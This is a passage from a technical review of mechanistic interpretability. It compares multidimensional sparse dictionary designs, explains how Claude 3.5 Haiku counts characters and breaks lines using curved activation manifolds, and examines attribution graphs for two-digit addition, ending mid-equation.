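Grouping latents reassembles a feature after the dictionary has split it. A researcher could instead change the training objective to prevent the split. The usual sparsity penalties count each latent separately, so a dictionary can keep the penalty low by covering a curve with many latents, each active on a different part of it. If the penalty counted whole subspaces instead, any point on a circle would count as one unit.

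Bhalla and colleagues call grouping a workaround. They want dictionaries whose basic objects are geometric, because groups recovered afterward can only be as good as the tiling they come from. In a joint review on Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can generate attribution graphs, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and other researchers from five organizations similarly suggest that new kinds of replacement model could learn structured spaces directly and keep the relationships between different inputs. They point out that current training objectives reward replacement models for preserving information but not geometry.

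Researchers have proposed at least three designs with multidimensional units. Subspace-aware sparse autoencoders and bilinear autoencoders reconstruct activations, as standard SAEs do, while sparse mixtures of linear transforms replace an MLP, as transcoders do.

### Groups that switch on together

The proofs about tiling by Dalili and Mahdavi lead up to a design of their own, the Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder (SASA). It divides the dictionary into groups of $r$ decoder vectors. For an activation $\mathbf{x}$, group $k$ computes a list of $r$ numbers,

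$$\mathbf{p}_k = E_k\,\mathbf{x}$$

The SASA keeps the $s$ groups whose lists $\mathbf{p}_k$ have the largest norms $\lVert\mathbf{p}_k\rVert$ and sets the others to zero. It then sums $D_k\,\mathbf{p}_k$ over the kept groups, where the columns of $D_k$ are the group's decoder vectors. The individual numbers in a group have no threshold and can be negative.

A group of width 2 is enough for the circle in the rotation example. A point at 18 degrees gives the list (0.95, 0.31), and a point at 198 degrees gives (−0.95, −0.31). Both have length 1 as vectors, so the gate responds the same way at every angle. The length gives the feature's intensity, and the list is the vector activation, which for a group node has to be assembled from separate latents.

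A wide enough group also avoids the covering bound, because it activates all the feature's dimensions at once and so reconstructs every point exactly with one active group. It may also need less data. If $N$ latents tile a feature and only one is active at a time, training needs on the order of $N\log N$ examples of the feature just to use each latent once. The amount of data matters because running Mistral 7B to collect activations took about 25 times as long as training the SASA on them.

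The training loss adds a second term to the reconstruction error:

$$L = \text{average of } \lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda_{\dim}\sum_k \lVert D_k E_k\rVert_*$$

The nuclear norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Penalizing it shrinks the directions a group hardly uses, so a group can end up with fewer effective dimensions than $r$. For a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the best solution sends almost every point to the same group if the group is wide enough and the penalty is not too strong. The proof does not cover activations that mix several features, as those in real models do.

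Their synthetic data did mix features, and the groups still worked well there. Under the tighter sparsity limit, an ordinary SAE spread each 16-dimensional feature over 647 latents, while a SASA with groups of width 8 used an average of 2.1 groups, close to the minimum of two. The SASA explained 83% of the variance in those features, compared with 47% for the SAE. The SAE did better on one-dimensional features, explaining 99.6% of the variance, compared with 92% for the SASA.

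### What the groups hold in real models

To see how redundant existing dictionaries are, Dalili and Mahdavi clustered the decoder vectors of published SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They divided the number of vectors in each cluster by the number of principal components needed to explain 80% of its variance. The median ratio was 2.18 for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral. Ten vectors that tile a circle would have a ratio of 5, while ten vectors that are all equally similar to one another, with no low-dimensional structure, would have a ratio of 1.25. The typical cluster is therefore somewhat redundant, but much less so than a tiled circle.

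In their main comparison, Dalili and Mahdavi tested a SASA against three kinds of SAE on GPT-2. The SASA had 4,096 groups of width 6, with 20 groups active per token. The SAEs had the same number of decoder vectors and the same target of 120 active values. Several of the tests measure absorption, which happens when the latents that usually represent a feature are weak or inactive and other latents represent it instead. In an attribution graph, absorption would make an expected node disappear on some prompts.

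| Measure on GPT-2 | SASA | Best of the three SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction score after reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Full absorption, first letters of words | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Average absorption, families such as weekdays and colors | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy in identifying the member of a family | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Accuracy of written explanations in predicting activity | 83.2% | 88.4% |

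The score for families favors the SASA because it treats six decoder vectors as one unit but scores ordinary latents individually. The first-letter test is fairer because it uses individual coordinates for both. The SASA's lead on that test depends on the sparsity setting, and with 60 active values a BatchTopK SAE did slightly better.

The test of family members is the most relevant to manifolds. A simple classifier must identify which weekday or color is present, using at most six numbers from units chosen because they detect weekdays or colors in general. A group that responds to weekdays usually also encodes which weekday it is. The SASA beat the best SAE by 17 percentage points with the six-number limit and by 8 when the classifier could use 24 numbers.

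In Mistral 7B, eight groups responded to month names, and two of them accounted for 67% of the activity. The dominant group arranged all twelve months in a ring in calendar order. To test the groups causally, Dalili and Mahdavi gave Mistral prompts that repeat an earlier sentence and stop just before the weekday. Removing the weekday group's subspace from the activation at the earlier weekday lowered the total probability of weekday names from 90% to 45%, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no effect. This is good evidence that the model uses the subspace to represent weekdays, but it doesn't show that the model uses positions within the group, because the intervention never turned one weekday into another.

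A group can also cover too many concepts. One group in GPT-2 responds to weekdays, months, years and seasons, each in its own region of a shared six-dimensional subspace. As a node in a graph, it would mean little more than "something about time" until someone worked out its internal layout. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that learning a subspace does not provide meaningful coordinates within it, and that they often had to inspect groups by hand.

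Attribution through a SASA would stay linear once the set of active groups is fixed, because each active group passes on $E_k\mathbf{x}$ unchanged. The edge from group $S$ to group $T$ would be the matrix $E_T J^{T} D_S$, and we would not have to find each group's members first. But the SASA models only the residual stream, so a complete graph would also need either a transcoder with the same kind of groups or the approximate MLP edges that Kamath and colleagues use with SAEs. Nobody appears to have published an attribution graph with SASA groups as nodes.

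### Latents that measure a squared length

Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, change the formula for a latent instead of tying latents together. In a bilinear autoencoder, a latent's activation is a quadratic function of the input:

$$z = \mathbf{x}^{T} W \mathbf{x} = \sum_j \lambda_j\,(\mathbf{v}_j^{T}\mathbf{x})^2$$

Here $W$ is a symmetric matrix with eigenvectors $\mathbf{v}_j$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_j$. If $W$ has two equal eigenvalues and the corresponding eigenvectors span the plane of a circle, $z$ is proportional to the squared distance from the origin within that plane, so one latent covers the whole circle. Covering a sphere takes three eigenvectors.

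The activation alone doesn't give the position, however. It is 0.95² + 0.31² = 1 at 18 degrees, and 1 at every other angle. Finding the angle requires projecting $\mathbf{x}$ onto the eigenvectors. A graph that recorded only $z$ would show the same value for Monday and Thursday, so each node would still need to record a vector.

The autoencoder reconstructs $\mathbf{x}\mathbf{x}^{T}$, the table of products of every pair of coordinates, instead of $\mathbf{x}$. The encoder and decoder are both linear in this larger space, so researchers can compare and combine latents using only the weights. A drawback is that the reconstruction loses the overall sign of $\mathbf{x}$, since $\mathbf{x}$ and $-\mathbf{x}$ have the same products.

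The first version of the method identified candidate manifolds from latents that interact strongly during reconstruction. In a small Qwen3 model, it found an off-center circle for the first digits of years. Dooms and Gauderis inspected about 50 candidates by eye and judged that roughly half had some nonlinear structure. The rest looked like one or a few straight directions.

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) is a fuller study that compares three versions of a bilinear autoencoder trained on Qwen 3.5. The "atomic" version allows each latent one direction, the "composite" version builds each latent from a few directions in a shared pool, and the "quadratic" version has no such limit. Composite latents reconstructed activations better than atomic ones, and quadratic latents did best. This is weak evidence for manifolds, because each version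 contains the previous one as a special case and should fit at least as well. The latents themselves are more informative. For example, one places uses of the word "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol.

Attribution to a quadratic latent is not linear. If the input is a sum of source activations $a_s$ times decoder vectors $\mathbf{d}_s$, then

$$z = \sum_s\sum_{s'} a_s\,a_{s'}\,\mathbf{d}_s^{T} W \mathbf{d}_{s'}$$

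As with attention scores, each term belongs to a pair of sources. Holding one copy of $\mathbf{x}$ fixed would restore one number per source, $a_s\,\mathbf{d}_s^{T}W\mathbf{x}$, and these numbers would still add up to $z$, but each would depend on everything else in the activation. Both papers leave causal tests to future work, and Dooms and Gauderis also list tracing across layers as a next step. No published attribution graph appears to use bilinear latents.

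### Transforms in place of latents

*Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary update from Anthropic, describes a replacement for the MLP itself. A sparse mixture of linear transforms (MOLT) predicts the MLP's output as

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = \sum_t g_t(\mathbf{x})\,M_t\,\mathbf{x}$$

Here $g_t$ is a gate, a single number that depends on how far $\mathbf{x}$ points along a learned direction and is zero on most inputs. When the gate is nonzero, it scales the result of applying the low-rank matrix $M_t$ to the residual stream. A transcoder latent has a similar gate but always writes the same vector, whereas a transform's output depends on where $\mathbf{x}$ lies, so one transform can move every point on a curve by the same rule.

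In the weekday problem, a transform whose gate opens on "two days from" could store the rotation by two days and apply it to any weekday. The four numbers that define the rotation would appear once, instead of being spread over 100 weights between latents.

On a middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest MOLTs reconstructed the MLP output better than transcoders with the same number of active units, 32 times as many parameters and 1,024 times as much training compute. In the 18-layer model, MOLTs also matched the MLP's response to small changes in its input much more closely, and they held up better than transcoders as the dictionaries grew. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured this weakness in transcoders for Gemma. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a transcoder's response can vary in at most as many directions as it has active latents, a limit that doesn't apply to MOLTs.

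However, comparing the methods by their number of active units favors MOLTs. The transforms for Haiku had ranks from 32 to 512, so ten active transforms can read from and write to at least 320 directions, while ten active latents use ten. The comparison shows that MOLTs take less compute to train to a given accuracy, but each active transform is much larger to interpret than an active latent.

MOLTs have attribution graphs, though only preliminary ones. A transform has no fixed decoder direction, so it can't serve as an ordinary node. Lindsey and colleagues instead label the edges between latents with the transforms they pass through, much as an edge might pass through an attention head. If the gate is held at its value for the prompt, the transform is a fixed matrix and attribution through it is linear. But as with attention, holding the gate fixed means the edge doesn't explain why the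 gate opened.

The nodes would still be single latents that tile the circles in the rotation example, so each prompt would still give four edges. But all four would have the same label, and a point on the opposite side of the circle would give four different edges with that same label. A reader comparing the two graphs could then see that both show the same computation, which graphs of single latents don't reveal without the labels.

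In practice, some transforms performed computations that made sense, but many edges went through transforms that select for common words such as "is" or "Assistant". In one case, a "France" latent fed a "Paris" latent through a "France" transform, which adds nothing to the explanation. Lindsey and colleagues describe the graphs as "somewhat more unwieldy" than transcoder graphs. When Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and other researchers wrote their joint review, nobody had reproduced the method on open models.

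### Choosing the size of a unit

One objection to these designs is that researchers have to choose the size of the units before training, without knowing how many dimensions the features have. The weekday circle needs two dimensions, the character count needs about six, and many features need only one. Units that are too small split a feature, while larger ones may combine several features if they have more dimensions than needed.

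Splitting is the milder problem in a SASA, since a 16-dimensional feature needs only two groups of width 8. For groups that are too wide, Dalili and Mahdavi rely on the nuclear-norm penalty, which they tested on synthetic features of one to eight dimensions using groups of width 10. The penalty lowered the effective dimension of groups matched to one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, still well above the true value of 1, and left groups matched to eight-dimensional features at about 7.9.

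Wider groups also reduce the number of features a SASA can represent at once. With 30 active values per token, it can activate five groups of width 6 or 15 groups of width 2. In a smaller GPT-2 dictionary, the narrower groups lowered average absorption for first letters from 14.9% to 7.7%, but raised it for concept families from 7.9% to 19.3%. The best width therefore depends on which features a researcher wants to trace.

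Composite bilinear latents don't have a fixed size. Dooms and colleagues allow only 0.1% of the entries in the matrix that mixes directions into latents to be nonzero, and training determines how these entries are distributed among the latents. Five dimensions were enough to capture most of the resulting latents well, and many needed only one. Without this limit, almost all latents used many dimensions. Their sizes therefore depend partly on the limit, so a latent with three dimensions isn't proof of a three-dimensional feature.

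Lindsey and colleagues use transforms of different ranks in a MOLT. For each transform of rank 512, there are 16 of rank 32, with intermediate numbers at the ranks in between. This worked better than giving every transform the same rank. Even the smallest rank is far above the two dimensions of a rotation, so a researcher may still have to find the rotation inside a larger matrix. Another design from the same period, the Mixture of Decoders, allows full-rank transforms by sharing parameters between them, but Lindsey and colleagues suspect that low ranks encourage narrower and more interpretable roles.

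Even if the units were the right size, the boundaries between them would remain unsettled. When Dooms and colleagues trained bilinear autoencoders that differed only in the strength of the sparsity penalty, individual latents agreed by 15% to 50%, while the overall subspaces agreed by more than 90% at similar sparsity levels. Multidimensional units, like single latents, therefore don't guarantee matching nodes across training runs.

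## The case for describing computation as transformations of manifolds

A researcher who already knows which quantity a model computes can avoid choosing units. They can average the model's activations for each value of the quantity, see what curve the averages trace, and work out what each attention head or MLP does to that curve. The explanation then consists of a few curves and the matrices that act on them.

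Gurnee and colleagues explain most of line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku as transformations of manifolds. Their attribution graph had already pointed to the relevant quantities: the length of each token, the number of characters in the current line, the width of earlier lines, and the number of characters remaining. Each quantity has its own curve. In the aluminum prompt, the current line has 42 characters. If the limit is 50, 8 characters remain, but the next word needs 9, including its space.

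### Counting with attention heads

The count starts from the token embeddings, which contain each token's length. The average embeddings for tokens of each length from 1 to 14 characters lie roughly on a circle in two dimensions and oscillate in a third. Haiku then adds up the lengths since the last newline, mostly with attention heads. Their outputs affect the count four times as much as the MLPs' outputs, so Gurnee and colleagues left the MLPs out of their analysis.

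Attention heads cannot easily add, because their attention weights always sum to one, which produces an average. A toy construction can still count the characters in a line by leaving unused attention on the last newline, which adds nothing to the output. The head starts the line with all its attention on that newline, and each new token takes 5% of the total. Each token adds a vector in one fixed direction, with a length proportional to its number of characters. After 42 characters, the output is 0.05 × 42 = 2.1 times the fixed direction, however the text divides into tokens. The output moves outward along a ray as the line grows, until no attention is left on the newline after 20 tokens.

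The real heads in Haiku's first layer are cruder. Each attends only to the newline for a certain number of tokens, which differs between heads, and then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The head that Gurnee and colleagues describe in most detail stays on the newline for about four tokens, during which it writes a vector that favors character counts of 5 to 20 and suppresses counts of 30 to 80. By the time its attention has left the newline completely, the line usually has about eight tokens of about five characters each, so the head favors a count of 40 by default. It favors 10 to 35 instead if the recent tokens are short, and higher counts if they are long.

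Each of these heads writes nearly along a straight line, but the sum of their outputs is curved. Suppose one head's output grows from zero as the count goes from 0 to 40 and then stays constant, while another's grows in a perpendicular direction as the count goes from 40 to 80. Their sum moves in the first direction and then in the second, with a corner at 40. More heads with overlapping ranges round off the corners. If both outputs grew over the same range, the sum would follow a straight line, so the curve depends on the outputs growing over different ranges.

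Five heads in layer 0 together predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97. The layer 1 heads repeat the procedure but also take the layer 0 estimate as input, so their individual outputs are already curved.

In an attribution graph, the same step appears as edges from latents for short, medium and long tokens into the counting latents, with roughly one edge per token for each active counting latent. These edges leave out part of the mechanism because the graph holds attention patterns fixed, and much of the count comes from how far attention has moved away from the newline. An account of each head includes that movement, but it isn't simple. Gurnee and colleagues call counting the most complicated mechanism they studied, and they don't know how Haiku combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one width. It might use the longest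 line, or an average that favors recent ones.

### Why the curve ripples

The curve of average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lies mostly within six dimensions. In the three dimensions with the most variance it looks like a helix, and in the other three it twists in a more complicated way. The averages for neighboring counts have a high cosine similarity, but as the counts get further apart, the similarity becomes negative and then positive again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern "ringing", after the oscillations that follow a sharp jump in a signal.

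They explain it as a compromise. Giving each count its own direction, perpendicular to the other 149, would prevent interference but use up dimensions that the model needs for other things, while using only a few dimensions makes some interference unavoidable. To find the form of this interference, they place the counts around a circle and write down an ideal similarity matrix, in which each point is similar to its neighbors and has zero similarity to all others. The best five-dimensional approximation keeps the five eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

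The ideal matrix looks the same from every point on the circle, so its eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves. The five largest are a constant and the waves that complete one or two cycles around the circle. If their eigenvalues are about equal, the point at angle $\theta$ has the coordinates

$$\mathbf{v}(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{5}}\left(1,\ \sqrt{2}\cos\theta,\ \sqrt{2}\sin\theta,\ \sqrt{2}\cos 2\theta,\ \sqrt{2}\sin 2\theta\right)$$

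and two points separated by an angle $\Delta$ have the similarity

$$g(\Delta) = \tfrac{1}{5}\left(1 + 2\cos\Delta + 2\cos 2\Delta\right)$$

| Angle between the points | 0° | 36° | 72° | 108° | 144° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 1 | 0.65 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.20 |

The table has the same sequence of positive, negative and positive values as Haiku's counts. The two-cycle waves also make the curve ripple. In a three-dimensional plot of the one-cycle waves and one of the two-cycle waves, the curve goes around once while rising and falling twice.

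Ripples also appear without eigenvectors. Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points confined to a sphere in six dimensions, with each point attracting its six nearest neighbors on either side and repelling the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve with the same ringing.

The rippled representations that the paper calls optimal are optimal only for its chosen similarity matrix. They still fit Haiku well. Sine and cosine waves explain at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible. Part of the gap arises because Haiku represents large counts less precisely than small ones, which a circle with evenly spaced points can't reproduce. Over the first few layers, the similarity between neighboring counts becomes more sharply peaked and the ringing gets stronger, as the construction predicts.

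*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) derives ripples from a different cause. How often two months occur near each other in text depends mainly on the time between them. The paper proves that a word embedding model trained on such statistics represents the months with sine and cosine waves, which get smaller as their frequency rises. The lowest-frequency waves form the circle of months, and the higher-frequency ones form the ripples. The circle remains even if the statistics omit every case of two months occurring together, because words such as "ski" also indicate the time of year. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries, including that of a sphere.

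Both explanations involve a matrix with the same symmetry, so they can't be distinguished by the ripples alone. The need to save dimensions seems the better explanation for Haiku's character count, because the count is not a word with its own statistics and the model has to construct it again on every line.

### Lining up the count with the width

Haiku detects the end of a line by comparing the count at the current token with the line width, which it represents on newline tokens. Gurnee and colleagues trained 150 probes for each quantity, one per value, and compared the probes' directions. In the residual stream, the count and width curves lie in mostly different directions. A count probe and a width probe are most similar when their values are equal, but even then their similarity is only about 0.25.

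One attention head, which the paper calls a boundary head, maps both curves into the same small space, using its query matrix for the count and its key matrix for the width. Their similarity there peaks close to 1, where the width is slightly larger than the count. The head therefore attends to the newline when the line is nearly full. A randomly chosen head from the same layer showed almost no relation between the two curves.

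Gurnee and colleagues call this operation a "twist". It requires a matrix that slides the whole curve along itself, so that each count moves to the place of a slightly larger one. The five-dimensional curve allows this. Let $S_\delta$ be the matrix that leaves the first coordinate alone, rotates the next two by $\delta$, and rotates the last two by $2\delta$. Then

$$S_\delta\,\mathbf{v}(\theta) = \mathbf{v}(\theta + \delta)$$

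for every $\theta$. Gurnee and colleagues prove the general case by starting in the full space with one dimension per count. Moving every coordinate along by one place carries each point to the next and leaves the similarity matrix unchanged. This shift therefore also preserves the subspace of the largest eigenvectors, so it slides the compressed curve in the same way. Most curves don't have this property, including the ones from the simulation with attracting and repelling points.

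Now write $\mathbf{v}(i)$ for the point that represents count $i$ and $\mathbf{v}(k)$ for the point that represents width $k$. If the head slides the count curve forward by $\varepsilon$ characters, its attention score is proportional to

$$\left(S_\varepsilon\,\mathbf{v}(i)\right)^{T}\mathbf{v}(k) = g(k - i - \varepsilon)$$

The score depends only on $k - i$, the number of characters remaining, and is highest when this number equals $\varepsilon$. The same head therefore works for any line width. The ringing in $g$ gives some wrong widths a positive score, but the softmax mostly removes the effect. If the head multiplies similarities by 10, a newline at the secondary peak of 0.20 gets about 3,000 times less attention than one at the main peak.

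QK attribution describes the same head by listing pairs of matching latents, and a document with 100-character lines would give different pairs from the aluminum prompt. The geometric description replaces all these pairs with one curve and one offset.

### Whether a straight code would be enough

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the head could not compare the count with the width if the code were one-dimensional. If both were lengths along a single direction, the head's score would be their product times a constant. A count of 45 in a 50-character line and a count of 30 in a 75-character line would get the same score, because both products are 2,250, although 5 characters remain in the first line and 45 in the second. For any given count, the score would also keep growing with the width and never peak.

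However, this argument assumes that both codes start at the origin. With a second, constant coordinate, straight lines can make the comparison. If the query is $(i, 1)$ and the key is $(1, 5 - k)$, their dot product is $i - k + 5$, which is positive when fewer than five characters remain. Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, give a similar example with a straight line and a parabola:

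$$(a,\ 1)\cdot(2b,\ -b^2) = a^2 - (a - b)^2$$

For any fixed $a$, this is largest when $b = a$. A head could therefore find a match between two numbers even if only one of them lay on a curve.

The stronger reason for a curved code is resolution. Normalization rescales the residual stream before each head reads it, so a head can distinguish two counts mainly by the angle between them. A straight line covers at most 180 degrees as seen from the origin, however long it is. A circle covers 360 degrees, and a rippled curve is longer still:

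| Code for 150 counts | Angle between neighboring counts |
|---|---|
| Straight line | at most 1.2° on average |
| Circle | 2.4° |
| Five-dimensional curve described above | 3.4° |
| Seven-dimensional curve, with waves of up to three cycles | 4.8° |

Each extra pair of waves separates neighboring counts further without making the activations longer. The number of characters remaining needs fewer dimensions than the count because it covers a smaller range, so its values can be further apart on a simpler curve.

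A model that represents numbers on a curve may not use the whole curve for every operation. Hindupur and colleagues trained a small attention model to output the largest number so far in a sequence. The attention head can choose the larger of two numbers using a product that keeps growing with the number, and they prove that a ray through the origin is the most efficient code for this. But a linear output layer without biases can't identify the chosen number from a ray alone. The trained model represented the numbers on a curve. The curve's longest direction held 70% of the variance and controlled which position the head chose, while its other directions identified the number. When they replaced only the values in these other directions with those from a different number, the model's output changed to that number at 92% of positions, and the head's choice of position hardly changed.

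Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, report that Qwen2.5-7B compares numbers mostly along straight directions, although it represents them on a curve. They favor a "clay-like" view, in which the model uses different projections of a manifold for different purposes, over a "crystal-like" view, in which the manifold's shape has to stay intact. Line breaking is a better candidate for the crystal-like view because the model needs to know how far apart the character count and the line width are, as well as which is larger. A rippled curve in a model's activations is therefore only a reason to look for a twist, and a researcher still has to examine the attention heads that read the curve.

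### Several heads for one distance

As in the earlier example with three attention heads, a single boundary head can't distinguish every distance. One head in Haiku gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining. Two other heads in the same layer twist the curve by different amounts. One head's output changes most between 10 and 20 characters remaining, and the other's between 5 and 15, so the three outputs together distinguish distances that one output can't separate.

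Each head's output again lies nearly along a line, and the summed outputs again form a curve. For distances below 40 characters, they are evenly spaced along the curve, and two dimensions account for 92% of the variance. Similar sets of about three heads appear in several layers.

After finding one boundary head, Gurnee and colleagues predicted that there were more, because one head's output wasn't curved enough to account for the representation. They then found them. This is the best evidence in the study that the geometry is more than a tidier way to present the graph. QK attributions for the first head would have listed the latents it matches, but wouldn't have implied that other heads were needed.

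In the graph, the heads' outputs activate latents that each cover a range of characters remaining. An edge into one of these latents may combine contributions from all three heads. Kamath and colleagues' method can separate the contributions by head, but we can only see why there are three heads by looking at how each head's contribution varies with distance.

### Deciding whether the next word fits

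By about 90% of the way through the model, Haiku has estimates of both the characters remaining and the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each value of each quantity from 1 to 15. The averages lie on two gently curved lines, one for each quantity, in nearly perpendicular subspaces.

This arrangement makes it easy to decide whether to break the line. If each quantity had exactly one direction of its own, the sum of the two vectors would be a point on a grid, with the characters remaining on one axis and the length of the next word on the other. The line should break whenever the word is longer than the remaining space, so the points that require a newline all lie on one side of a diagonal. With 8 characters remaining, and counting a space with each word, "aluminum" is at (8, 9), on the newline side, and "tin" is at (8, 4), on the other. If both quantities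 used the same direction, only their total would be available. A 9-character word with 8 characters remaining would look the same as an 8-character word with 9 remaining, although only the second fits.

To test this on real text, Gurnee and colleagues fitted a separating plane to the averages in three dimensions and used it to predict whether the next token should be a newline, with an AUROC of 0.91. Some of the errors come from reducing the activations to three dimensions, and others from Haiku predicting the wrong next word.

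Of the 225 combinations of 1 to 15 characters remaining and a word of 1 to 15 characters, 105 require a newline. In the graph, a family of latents covers these combinations, with each latent active in part of the region, and another family suppresses the newline when the word just fits. The plane is a much shorter description, but it omits that some latents in both families also suppress longer tokens in general. If the model predicts the wrong next word, the actual next word still has to be short enough to fit.

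A plane that separates the averages also doesn't show how the model uses them. In Qwen, Hindupur and colleagues found a similar plane in which a straight line separates the two possible answers. But some of Qwen's MLP neurons first compare the numbers within small ranges, and later neurons combine the results, so the model doesn't simply apply that line. Haiku's families of latents could reflect a similar process.

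Gurnee and colleagues regard the plane as only part of the explanation. The plane covers the case where the next word is a single token of known length, but many words have several tokens, and the model may assign probability to several words of different lengths. Ideally, a model would give the newline the probability of every word that is too long to fit on the line. Haiku doesn't seem to do this, since its predictions at the end of a line are quite different from its predictions for the same text without newlines.

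### Two descriptions of the same count

Gurnee and colleagues call the relationship between latents and curves a duality. Apart from reconstruction error, the activations of the ten counting latents contain the same information as a position on the curve. The latents work like overlapping local maps, and the two or three active ones together locate a point. The curve has a single coordinate, the count itself, for the whole range. An attention head can also be described in two ways, as a table of weights between latents or as a matrix that moves a curve.

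The two descriptions are useful for different things. Gurnee and colleagues used latents to find the relevant quantities without labels, and the curve to understand the boundary heads. They used the six-dimensional subspace containing the curve for interventions, and the 150 probes to read the weights of individual heads. An activation's distance from the origin within the subspace also indicates how confident the model is in its estimate, which its position along the curve does not.

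The duality is not exact, because the curve is made of averages. Averaging over every line with the same count hides how line width affects some of the counting latents, so here the latents contain more detail than the curve. Averaging also hides noise, so the curve doesn't show how reliably the model places any one token on it. After layer 1, probes for the count have a typical error of 5 characters, but the right answer in the aluminum prompt depends on a single character. Later layers sharpen the estimate.

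### What the geometric description requires

The biggest limitation is that researchers must know the variable and be able to assign it a value on every token. Character counts are ideal because a short program can compute them for any text. The meaning of the next word has no known coordinates, so the explanation of line breaking switches from curves to latents where that word enters the computation.

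The work is also slow, because for each quantity the team had to build a dataset, average activations or train probes, find the heads that use the curve, and examine those heads' weights. They expect this to be difficult for concepts that are hard to parametrize. Even for line breaking, they did not study how Haiku handles uncertainty about the count, documents whose line width changes, or special cases such as links and footnotes in markup. They call the study "an existence proof more than a general recipe" and want methods that find such structures without supervision.

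Researchers can also use a geometric description to train a model. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to bring its count representation closer to an ideal helix, without training it on where to break lines. Its average line-breaking error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task. An attribution graph for one prompt can't provide a comparable target because it doesn't specify where the other counts should lie.

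## Whether single-latent graphs show how a model adds

In the line-breaking study, one team found both the latents and the curve in the same model, and the two descriptions agreed apart from reconstruction error. For two-digit addition, the descriptions come from different teams and may conflict. A graph of single latents for Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to show the model looking up memorized results. A geometric study of other models concludes that they add numbers by rotating them around circles.

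Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, distinguishes two ways a transcoder can fail. It fails at simplicity when it describes the model's mechanism correctly but in too many pieces, and at faithfulness when it produces the right outputs by a mechanism the model doesn't use. Olah treats feature manifolds as a simplicity problem and worries more about faithfulness. Splitting up a manifold might cause both failures in the case of addition.

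### The graph for 36 + 59

Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and traced its answer, 95. Addition is unusually easy to study because a researcher can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plot where each latent is active. On this task, the plot describes the latent completely. A latent for the size of the sum produces a diagonal stripe, and a latent for final digits produces a grid. The plots also exposed mistakes in interpretation. Based on ordinary text, the team had thought one latent meant "the sum ends in 5", but it responds only when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9.

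That latent, "_6 + _9", is part of a path that computes the ones digit. Latents for the final digits of the two numbers activate it, and it activates a latent for sums that end in 5. Ameisen and colleagues call it a lookup-table latent because it links a pair of inputs to a result, like an entry in an addition table. In a parallel low-precision path, a latent for "about 36 plus about 60" activates one for "the sum is near 92". These two paths and a medium-precision path combine late in the model. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 is enough to pick out 95.

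To test the graph, the team set groups of latents to the negative of their original values. Suppressing the latents for the 6 in 36 shut down the ones-digit path and left the low-precision path mostly intact. Haiku then answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. Suppressing the latents for the 9 should likewise give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. Suppressing the low-precision latents weakened that path but left the ones digit intact. These results are good evidence that Haiku computes the ones digit and the rough size separately, but much weaker evidence of how it computes either one.

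*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the "_6 + _9" latent can be active in text that contains no written sums, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volumes count up from 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. Replacing the latent with "_9 + _9" changed the predicted year to 1998. Haiku's own explanations don't help identify the mechanism. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, although the graph for its answer contained the same lookup-table latents.

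### Why no latent can add in one step

Lookup-table latents are partly a consequence of how a latent works. Suppose attention heads copy information about both numbers to the "=" token, with the same attention weights for every sum. A latent there has the preactivation

$$h(x,y) = u(x) + v(y) + b$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the contributions of the two numbers and $b$ is a constant. Now suppose we want a latent that is active whenever the sum is 5. It has to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But

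$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If both terms on the left are above the latent's threshold, at least one on the right must be too. The latent is therefore also active for 1 + 3 or for 2 + 4, which have the wrong sums. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. It means that the replacement model needs an intermediate step between copying the two numbers and representing their sum, and they found lookup-table latents in that position. Latents for "_6 + _9" and "_7 + _8" can each respond to one kind of pair, and a later latent for "ends in 5" can collect their outputs.

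Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues describe the "_6 + _9" latent as active for 6 and 9 in either order. Given the constraint, if its only inputs were copied digits, it would also have to be active for 6 + 6 or 9 + 9. Either it is sometimes active for one of those sums, or it receives input from an earlier step that has already combined the numbers.

Ameisen and colleagues apply the constraint to the model's neurons as well as to the latents, but it doesn't hold for every model. The MLPs in Llama are gated, which means that each neuron multiplies two readings of its input. Its activation is $\text{SiLU}(g)\,u$, where $g$ and $u$ are both weighted sums and SiLU is a smooth function with the same sign as its input. If

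$$g = x + y - 4.5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad u = 5.5 - x - y$$

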